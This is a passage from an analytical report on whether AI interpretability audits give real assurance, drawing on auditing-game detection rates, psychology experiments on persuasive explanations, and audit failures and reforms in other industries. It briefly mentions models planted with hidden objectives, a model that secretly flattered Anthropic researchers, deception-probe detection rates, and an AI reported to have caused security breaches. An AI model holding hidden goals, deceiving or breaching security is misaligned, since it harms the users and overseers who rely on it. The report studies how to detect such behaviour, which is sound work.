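An auditor who finds nothing has no equivalent way to confirm the result, so its value depends on how often the method would have caught a flaw. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is free of that kind of flaw by

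(1 − f) / (1 − d)

For a method that never raises a false alarm, f is 0 and the factor is 1 / (1 − d). The figures below make that generous assumption except for the probe, and treat a failed search as a clean result:

| Method and flaw | Detection rate | Effect of a clean result on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looking for the 2025 objective, without training data or the natural language autoencoder | Under 3% | Less than × 1.03 |
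| The same, with the natural language autoencoder | 12–15% | × 1.1 to 1.2 |
| AuditBench agent with chat only | 35.5% | × 1.6 |
| AuditBench agent with the best tool, which uses no internals | 58.0% | × 2.4 |
| *AgentDecept* probe for falsification, at 1% false alarms | 18.9% | × 1.2 |

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a model having no hidden objective, and an agent using the natural language autoencoder finds none. If the method detects 15% of hidden objectives, the odds rise only to about 4.7 to 1. For the odds to reach 80 to 1, it would need to detect 95% of them without false alarms.

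Repeating an audit helps only if the new attempt could find what the old one missed. In AuditBench, none of the internal tools helped the agent discover that a model praised only Anthropic researchers, so more clean results from the same tools would add hardly any evidence. A different test exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one such model. The researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

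An audit that finds no flaws can still be strong evidence if the auditors have measured their detection rate on similar flaws. To measure it, a developer could include several sabotaged and several healthy copies of the product in the same audit, without telling the auditors which were which. If the auditors caught 19 of 20 sabotaged copies and flagged none of the healthy ones, their failure to find that kind of flaw in the real product would be good evidence that it wasn't there. If they caught only three, the same result should barely change a reader's view of the product, even if it came with a long circuit analysis.

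## Experiments on how readers respond to explanations

A report that finds no problems gives an unsafe system false legitimacy when readers trust the report more than the method's detection rate justifies. Nobody seems to have tested whether regulators respond this way to circuit analyses. But psychologists have studied for almost 20 years whether scientific detail makes a poor explanation more convincing, and computer scientists have run similar experiments with explanations of AI systems.

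### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues started this line of research in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes their method. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry, a detail that explained nothing further.

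The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the sentence about brain scans raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

In a safety report, an irrelevant circuit could play the same part as the frontal lobe did in these explanations.

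Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on laypeople that found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. Psychologists generally count 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. Without the outliers, irrelevant neuroscience raised people's satisfaction and sense of understanding by 0.28, but their agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09. By this evidence, a needless circuit analysis might make an official feel better informed without doing much to change their mind.

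Images seem to matter less than text. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) found little support for the popular claim that brain images are unusually persuasive, and the meta-analysis also found weaker effects for images than for text. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that neuroscience and greater length each made explanations more satisfying. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained.

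Väth and colleagues obtained mixed results. Between 2008 and 2022, they asked 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen to each rate one version of the explanation about knowing facts, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the brain scans lowered the good explanation's score from 0.83 to 0.28 and left the bad one's at about zero. In an online study with 430 people and 18 findings, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

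The online study also found that experts were no better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones, which should worry anyone who relies on expert readers. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing.

Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they judge explanations. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and faulted the same study when it didn't. Executives might judge good and bad news about a model's internals in the same way, but no executives took part in the experiments.

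### When people can see how a model works

An accurate, relevant explanation might still make readers worse at noticing errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

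The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Anyone who saw the formula could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000. Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The effect sizes below are calculated from the reported test statistics.

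| Participants | What was different | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Real New York prices | People stayed closer to the wrong price, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | The same, by about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800, without a warning | A shorter test with two very unusual apartments | People stayed closer to the wrong price, by about 0.4 |
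| 800, with a warning | A message said that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

The last two rows are halves of the same experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The formula did help people understand the model. When the model used only two facts about each apartment, people who could see the formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

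The researchers, by contrast, read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed an apartment to expose the mistake. Wang and colleagues similarly used their circuit to predict which sentences would confuse GPT-2 small. Access to a model's workings seems to help people who are looking for a failure more than people who are deciding whether to accept an answer.

Visual explanations, like formulas, can do harm. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 online workers tried to guess which wrong label a model had given. Showing them visual explanations of the model's choice reduced their accuracy by roughly 10%.

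### Data scientists

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts explaining the model. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average.

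The charts showed a spike at 38 that was evidence of a flaw, but most of the 11 participants explained it away, and only four questioned it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems they were tested on and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the names switched around, so that the least important facts about a person appeared to be the most important. This is close to a test of explanations that carry no information, or worse, false information. The results were mixed:

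- People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable.
- They were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable.
- They rated the model just as ready for deployment.

About two-thirds of all participants rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale. This was partly reasonable, because the models were right about 90% of the time and some participants cited their performance figures. But nonsensical explanations didn't stop people from recommending the model, even when those explanations made them doubt it. About half the participants did not understand what the scores in the charts measured.

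Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings for deployment. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*, a smaller study with similar results. They found that curiosity motivated novices to use interpretability tools, while efficiency and caution motivated experts.

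### Trust and accuracy in recent experiments

Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 find that explanations raise trust, but many don't check whether the extra trust is deserved. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system that searches for good settings. They trusted it more when it came with explanations, whether these were pictures, rules or ordinary language. Their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was did not show the same improvement.

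Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining a model's decisions, with and without an AI-written commentary. The commentary raised their sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. The experiment measured how well people felt they understood, so these gains could reflect better understanding or just greater comfort.

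In the experiment closest to a circuit-level report, *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 members of the public to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a colourful wheel showing how empathetic, honest or toxic the chatbot was likely to be, based on the activations their instructions produced in the model. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

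People who saw the wheel trusted their chatbot more, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for those who didn't (0.46 standard deviations). They rated the wheel's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they didn't revise their instructions more often, produce chatbots with different personalities, or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour.

This result only weakly supports the claim that internal evidence creates unearned trust. The difference in trust was barely significant (p = 0.042), it was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and trust did not grow significantly more in one group than in the other during the experiment. The wheel was also sometimes right. One participant had asked for honesty, saw a low honesty score on the wheel, and then received false information from the chatbot.

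Researchers need to include wrong answers to find out whether trust is deserved. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants, in five groups of 25, couldn't easily solve the problems themselves and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy.

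| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | About 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75.0% | About 58% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.6% | About 52% | 56.2% |
| The AI's full written reasoning | 76.0% | About 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | About 47% | 60.4% |

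Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, but in their data an argument in favour of the answer did help people a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. It raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about five. Misplaced trust was also highest in the group with no explanation, where 47.3% of accepted answers were wrong. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

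Arguments for and against an answer helped readers most when the answer was wrong, which fits the apartment experiments. People made better judgements when a warning, an opposing argument or their own earlier estimate prompted them to consider that the model might be wrong. A company will usually argue only one side in its report to a regulator.

Explanations can also help by giving readers the information they need. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. People did not understand the model significantly better when they saw scores for each input's importance or examples of a single change that would alter its prediction. Seeing a range of values that would alter the prediction improved both their understanding and their demonstrated trust. A range shows where the model's behaviour changes, which is more useful for predicting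 its output in new cases than a list of important inputs.

### The missing experiment on regulators

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment on how regulators, auditors or other officials respond to circuit-level reports. Existing results could overstate or understate how easily these reports would impress them. Officials have more time than online volunteers, can ask for advice and may have to defend their decisions, so they may be harder to impress. But many are experts in law or accounting, which may not help them judge technical explanations in another field. Scientists outside neuroscience, for example, are also susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience.

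Researchers could run the experiment with models from auditing games. Each official would receive the results of behavioural tests on one model and estimate the probability that it was free of a certain flaw. The researchers would then randomly give the official one of four additions:

- no further evidence;
- a circuit-level report from a procedure with a known record of detecting that flaw;
- an equally long and accurate report on an unrelated circuit, such as the one for Mary and John;
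- a plain description of the model, of the same length, with nothing about its internals.

The official would then give a new estimate and decide whether to approve the model. Suppose officials' first estimate is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The unrelated circuit shouldn't change it. If their estimate rises to 90%, or 9 to 1, irrelevant evidence has multiplied their odds by 2.25. If the plain description has the same effect, the cause is probably length rather than the circuit. If officials respond as strongly to the unrelated circuit as to the relevant one, they can't distinguish real assurance from a compliance ritual.

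Half of the relevant reports should be unfavourable. This would test whether decision-makers fail to act on alarming internal evidence, as Redwood Research predicts, and whether they are as sceptical of good news.

The main difficulty would be finding enough officials. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is the average effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation. They could use fewer people if each official assessed several models. But they should not show anyone the same model both with and without a circuit, because irrelevant neuroscience has a stronger effect when people can compare the two versions, and a regulator normally receives only one.

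## Audit failures and field experiments in other industries

For decades, governments and customers have relied on private inspectors to check factories, dams and bonds. Some of what those inspectors approved later killed people or wiped out investments. But a large field experiment has shown that changing who chooses and pays auditors, and checking their work, can make their reports far more accurate.

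### Why checks turn into ceremonies

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt departments, procedures and technologies because society expects a responsible organisation to have them. A safety department makes a company look modern and careful, helps it raise money, and gives it a defence against accusations of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer.

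Close inspection would threaten this arrangement, because it could reveal that the official procedures don't suit the work or don't produce results. Organisations therefore separate the procedures from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The organisations keep the official procedures, let professionals work as they see fit, and avoid collecting data on outcomes. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". Inspections continue, but mostly as ceremonies. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to cooperate, since taking credentials at face value is less disruptive than checking them.

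An AI company would fit this description if it published a circuit-level report with every model but the people who decide on releases never read the reports. Like a compliance ritual, this doesn't require anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent".

Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts that ceremony will be more common where outsiders struggle to judge an organisation's output. Carmakers have to care about results because customers and governments can inspect a car and take legal action over a bad one. It is much harder to prove that a school taught someone badly, and Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools. Outsiders would probably also struggle to judge a claim that a model has no hidden objective. But Meyer and Rowan offered hypotheses and examples rather than measurements, and they took no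 position on whether ceremonial organisations do worse overall.

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, made a related argument about auditing, which had spread from company accounts to public services and elsewhere. According to the London School of Economics, where Power teaches accounting, organisations introduced numerical performance measures to become "auditable". They set up targets, records and internal controls because an auditor can check those more easily than the work itself. The auditor then examines how the organisation monitors itself, much as outside auditors will examine AI companies' controls under the White House accord.

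Power had set out the idea in a 1994 essay, which Maltby (2007) reviews critically in *There is no such thing as audit society*. In the essay, Power argues that audits mainly produce comfort. The public expects more from audits than they deliver, and this gap suits both auditors and regulators. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can appear to be in control. Because the public rarely finds out whether an audit succeeded, it responds to its worries by asking for more audits.

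Maltby objects that Power never defines an audit, which lets Power treat financial, medical and environmental audits as one phenomenon. More seriously, Maltby accuses Power of an "aversion to empirics". In 2003, Power proposed that researchers concentrate on finding evidence of audits' negative consequences, which is a poor way to learn how common those consequences are. Hood and colleagues, who studied public management in eight countries, concluded that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called the theory "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters had picked cases because they showed the expected result.

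Maltby also points out that some audits embarrass the companies that pay for them. In 1997, an audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam. This example shows that Power's theory isn't enough to determine whether a particular audit is a ceremony, because somebody has to compare what the auditors reported with what was true. It doesn't show that audits usually work, and Maltby's paper is a polemic against a single essay.

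### Three certificates that were wrong

The best-known certificates are the ones that turned out to be wrong, so the next three cases show how false assurance can arise but not how often it does.

In August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A local subcontractor did the inspection, and factories pay for their own certification. About three weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Karachi court later convicted two men of arson, which no inspector could have predicted. But anyone who visits a factory can see bars on its windows. Locked exits are easier to miss, because managers can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it afterwards.

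The Brumadinho dam in Brazil held back waste from an iron ore mine owned by the mining company Vale. In September 2018, the Brazilian branch of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company that Vale had hired, declared the dam stable. It collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD already had evidence of the danger. Its own engineers had calculated a safety factor (the dam's strength divided by the load on it) of 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued Vale, alleging that it had obtained stability certificates by fraud and misled investors, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

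Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to thousands of securities backed by risky American mortgages. The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies. US Senate investigators reported in 2011 that the agencies had later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings from 2006 and 2007 to junk.

The rating agencies may have had better information than their ratings suggested. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debts that often included mortgage securities. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted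 later downgrades. A study by Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

In all three cases, the client paid for the certificate. Clients also pay for most of the certificates that turn out to be right, so these cases alone don't show that the payment caused the failures. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its auditor directly, so they had to create one to find out how much this arrangement matters.

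### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certification for a false report, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

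Nobody involved trusted the reports. Auditors and plants said $200 to $300 was enough to buy one. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers complained that the programme was useless because the regulator had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the programme and ordered the regulator to ensure that the data "does not collect dust". Plants had filed their audits and the regulator had received them, but pollution continued, which is the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

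Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants that needed this type of audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them in the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
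- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent measurement under both systems.

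The clearest results are for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the repeat checks found 59% of them above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading is low enough to pass but not low enough to raise suspicion. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

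The low price of audits and the large number of plants reported slightly below the limit suggest that figures were invented. Plants knew when the auditors were coming, so some could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, which would also make the auditors' readings lower than those from a surprise visit. But this would be unlikely to put so many plants just under the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows follow from the paper's estimates, assuming auditors never reported a reading as above the limit when it was within it.

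| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of readings above the limit that auditors reported as within it | 65% | 14% |
| Effect of a passing report on the odds that the reading was within the limit | × 1.5 | × 7 |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to 5%. The share of passing reports that were false fell from about one in three to about one in twelve. The old reports had some value, because 15% of readings failed even then, but a regulator learned little from a pass.

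Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading for a plant in the new system. This suggests that the new system changed how firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. However, when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports with the repeat checks, the improvement was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

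### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

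The evidence on bonuses for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. However, the researchers introduced the bonuses for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

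More honest reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few very high readings at plants in the old system increased the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

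J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that plants cut their air and water pollution by 28%. That percentage is easier to picture than the standard deviations in which the researchers' paper gives its main results, but the reduction the paper found in air pollution could have been due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and many of them remained above the limit. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its inspectors found a plant exceeding the limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of its responses were severe, such as a closure notice or an order to cut off the electricity. For plants at more than ten times the limit, more than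 70% of responses were severe. Accurate audits changed what plants did when a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. By the same reasoning, an honest report about an AI model may change little if nobody would delay a release because of it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

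Gujarat adopted much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks by academic auditors, and that it introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. A reform that threatened auditors' business was therefore politically possible, although it took three years to put into practice.

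### Hiring tools and missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Employers must post a summary of the results, but the law sets no limit on how large the differences may be.

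Few employers seem to have posted anything. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found audits from only 18, or about 5%. This doesn't mean that the other 95% broke the law. An employer might have no audit on its website because:

- it doesn't use automated hiring tools;
- it uses one but has decided that the law doesn't cover it;
- it had an audit done and didn't like the results;
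- it posted the audit somewhere the researchers didn't find it;
- it ignored the law.

Like Wright and colleagues before them, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) note in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* that the law gives companies substantial discretion over whether it covers their tools. An employer can therefore decide that a tool needs no audit even if the tool is biased and strongly affects who gets hired.

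Missing audits also make the posted ones harder to interpret. If employers with bad results don't post them, the posted audits will look good no matter how many tools are biased. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where 26% to 36% of plants under the old system filed no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file. They could detect this only because they also measured pollution at plants that had filed no audit.

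A city could make a missing audit more informative by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool. An employer with a covered tool and no audit would then have to break the law openly or make a false statement. A similar requirement would help with circuit-level reports, because if developers may choose whether to publish one, a reader who sees only favourable reports can't tell how many unfavourable ones went unpublished.

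### DNA software that met its standard

Jin and colleagues studied what happens when the audits exist and are public. Their subject was software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA from crime scenes, often a mixture from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence | the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture as if it is not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

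A laboratory has to test such software before using it on real cases. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020 by a standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets out what the tests should cover. The tests are supposed to establish which kinds of DNA sample the software can handle reliably. Judges may treat compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence, as one federal court did when it found that the software met the relevant standards.

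Jin and colleagues found only five laboratory reports in the public repository, although they estimated that about 100 should exist. All five concerned STRmix, and they ran to more than 280 pages in total. The researchers listed every requirement in the standard and checked whether some passage in each report could satisfy it. They concluded that all five reports could count as compliant. They then compared the tests with the standard's own stated aims:

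| What the standard aims for | What the reports contained |
|---|---|
| Tests of the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two reports gave the software the true number of people in each mixture, which an analyst would have to estimate |
| Accuracy tests that include simple two-person mixtures | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person |
| Performance requirements set in advance | Results described as "high" or "as expected", often with no stated requirement |
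| Enough samples for reliable results | No explanation of why the number was sufficient; one test of consistency used a single sample |
| Limits on the samples that the software may analyse | None based on the failures observed |

The first gap could matter a great deal in court. In one New York test that did use analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of those errors led the software to exclude people who had contributed. If a laboratory gives the software the true number during a test, the test can't detect these errors, which can still occur in casework.

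The reports also explained failures away. A New York report described some false matches as "not a failure of STRmix". Another said that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but included no experiment to test this. In the Maryland State Police's tests, the software wrongly matched up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed DNA and missed up to 16% of those who had. The report concluded that the software had performed as expected. No requirement had been set in advance, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

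Jin and colleagues trace much of this to the standard's wording. It directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of estimating the wrong number of people, and a laboratory can do both with very little testing. It also lists accuracy and user input as separate items, so a laboratory can cover each without measuring how user errors affect accuracy. The AI Act's call for "an assessment" of measures to help users interpret outputs could also be met with very little testing.

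The study shows what the standard permits more clearly than what it caused. Of the five reports, only Maryland's claims to comply with the standard, and three were written before it existed. The researchers chose the most permissive reading whenever the wording was unclear, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, but their criticisms rest on passages in public documents that others can check.

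Courts have sometimes enforced the limits of these tests. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the crime scene samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In a third, the judge admitted some results and excluded others. A laboratory report can therefore count against the side that relies on it, but only if it states a range that a sample can fall outside. In a circuit-level report, a developer might set an equivalent limit by stating that it tested a refusal circuit only on short English requests and that nobody should cite the results for anything else.

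### Limits of the comparison

A list of famous audit failures will make auditing look worse than it is, because people remember the Brumadinho dam, which collapsed, but not the dams that owners strengthened after an inspector refused to approve them. Hood and colleagues found the same mistake in the theory of the audit society.

Aviation may be an example of auditing that works. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that since the 1960s the industry has audited how an aircraft's parts work together, and that these audits are now mandatory for all aircraft. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are an exception. Boeing's control software had gone into service without adequate review, and pilots weren't trained to handle its errors. Such failures are rare in aviation, though strict design rules and pilot training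 must also be part of the reason.

Davis and colleagues identify three conditions that these audits meet. The auditors are independent, they follow a traceable process based on a recognised standard, and they test the same level of the system that the claim is about. An aircraft manufacturer can't show that the whole aircraft is safe by testing its parts one at a time. A circuit-level report fails the third condition if a developer uses it to support a claim about a complete product, with its tools, safeguards and users.

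The Gujarat reforms would also be harder to apply to AI developers. The experiment had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. An auditor can measure a plant's pollution in a day but may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. Longer assignments would save effort but also give the auditor and the company more time to become comfortable with each other.

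The biggest difference is that these industries could measure what they were certifying, while nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model has a hidden objective. A second engineer can return to a factory chimney with the same equipment and get a comparable reading. Investors eventually learn whether borrowers repaid their mortgages. A forensic laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the software identifies them.

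Repeat checks could mislead without a reliable second measurement. Analysts can disagree even when they have no motive to, as Mahale's simulated analysts usually did, so a regulator couldn't conclude that an auditor had been careless or dishonest just because a checker found a different circuit. Paying auditors for agreement, as in Gujarat, might encourage everyone to use the same popular settings.

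Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check an auditor, from a theoretical paper by Rahman. The person paying for the audit secretly changes the thing under examination and sees whether the auditor reports the change. The researchers in Gujarat didn't need to do this, because pollution varies by itself and they could measure it again. Auditors of AI models are easier to test this way than dam inspectors, because a developer can safely plant a flaw in a copy of a model, as in auditing games, while nobody could safely weaken a dam. But they may be worse than dam inspectors at finding flaws that nobody planted.

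## Who commissions and publishes interpretability work

In Gujarat, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. AI developers have even more control over most interpretability work on their own products, because they employ the researchers, own the model and decide what to publish.

The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary and many are confidential.

| Who does the work | Who pays | What they can examine | Who decides what to publish |
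|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | The developer | Everything, including unreleased models | The developer |
| Start-ups that sell interpretability | Investors and customers | Open models, and whatever customers show them | The start-up or the customer, depending on the contract |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Donors, grants or fees | Whatever the developer agrees to | The evaluator, often after the developer has removed confidential details |
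| Public institutes | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Academics | Universities and grants | Mostly open models | The academics |
| Banks checking their own models | The bank | Models they built, but rarely the weights of models they bought | The bank, which answers to its supervisors |

The researchers with the most access to a model tend to have the least freedom to publish. Anthropic's researchers can study the internals of an unreleased Claude model, but the company decides what they publish. Mahale could publish an unfavourable flip rate without anyone's permission, but it was for GPT-2 small, an openly available model. Few of these organisations disclose their spending on interpretability, so ranking them by it would be guesswork.

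Banks approach interpretability as part of managing model risk, the danger that a faulty model will cause them to lose money or break the law. In 2011, US banking regulators asked banks to arrange "effective challenge" of their models by people who are competent to find faults, have an incentive to look for them, and have enough influence to get the model changed. There is little public evidence that banks use circuit analysis for this. The same three conditions can be used to judge an AI company's interpretability team. Such a team is plainly competent, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it has enough influence to get a model changed.

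The roles can also overlap. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire was therefore assessing a company that had considered buying it and that competes with one of its investors. These ties are a good reason for the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols, though they don't show that Goodfire's findings will be biased, and the two interests might favor opposite findings.

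### Access by invitation

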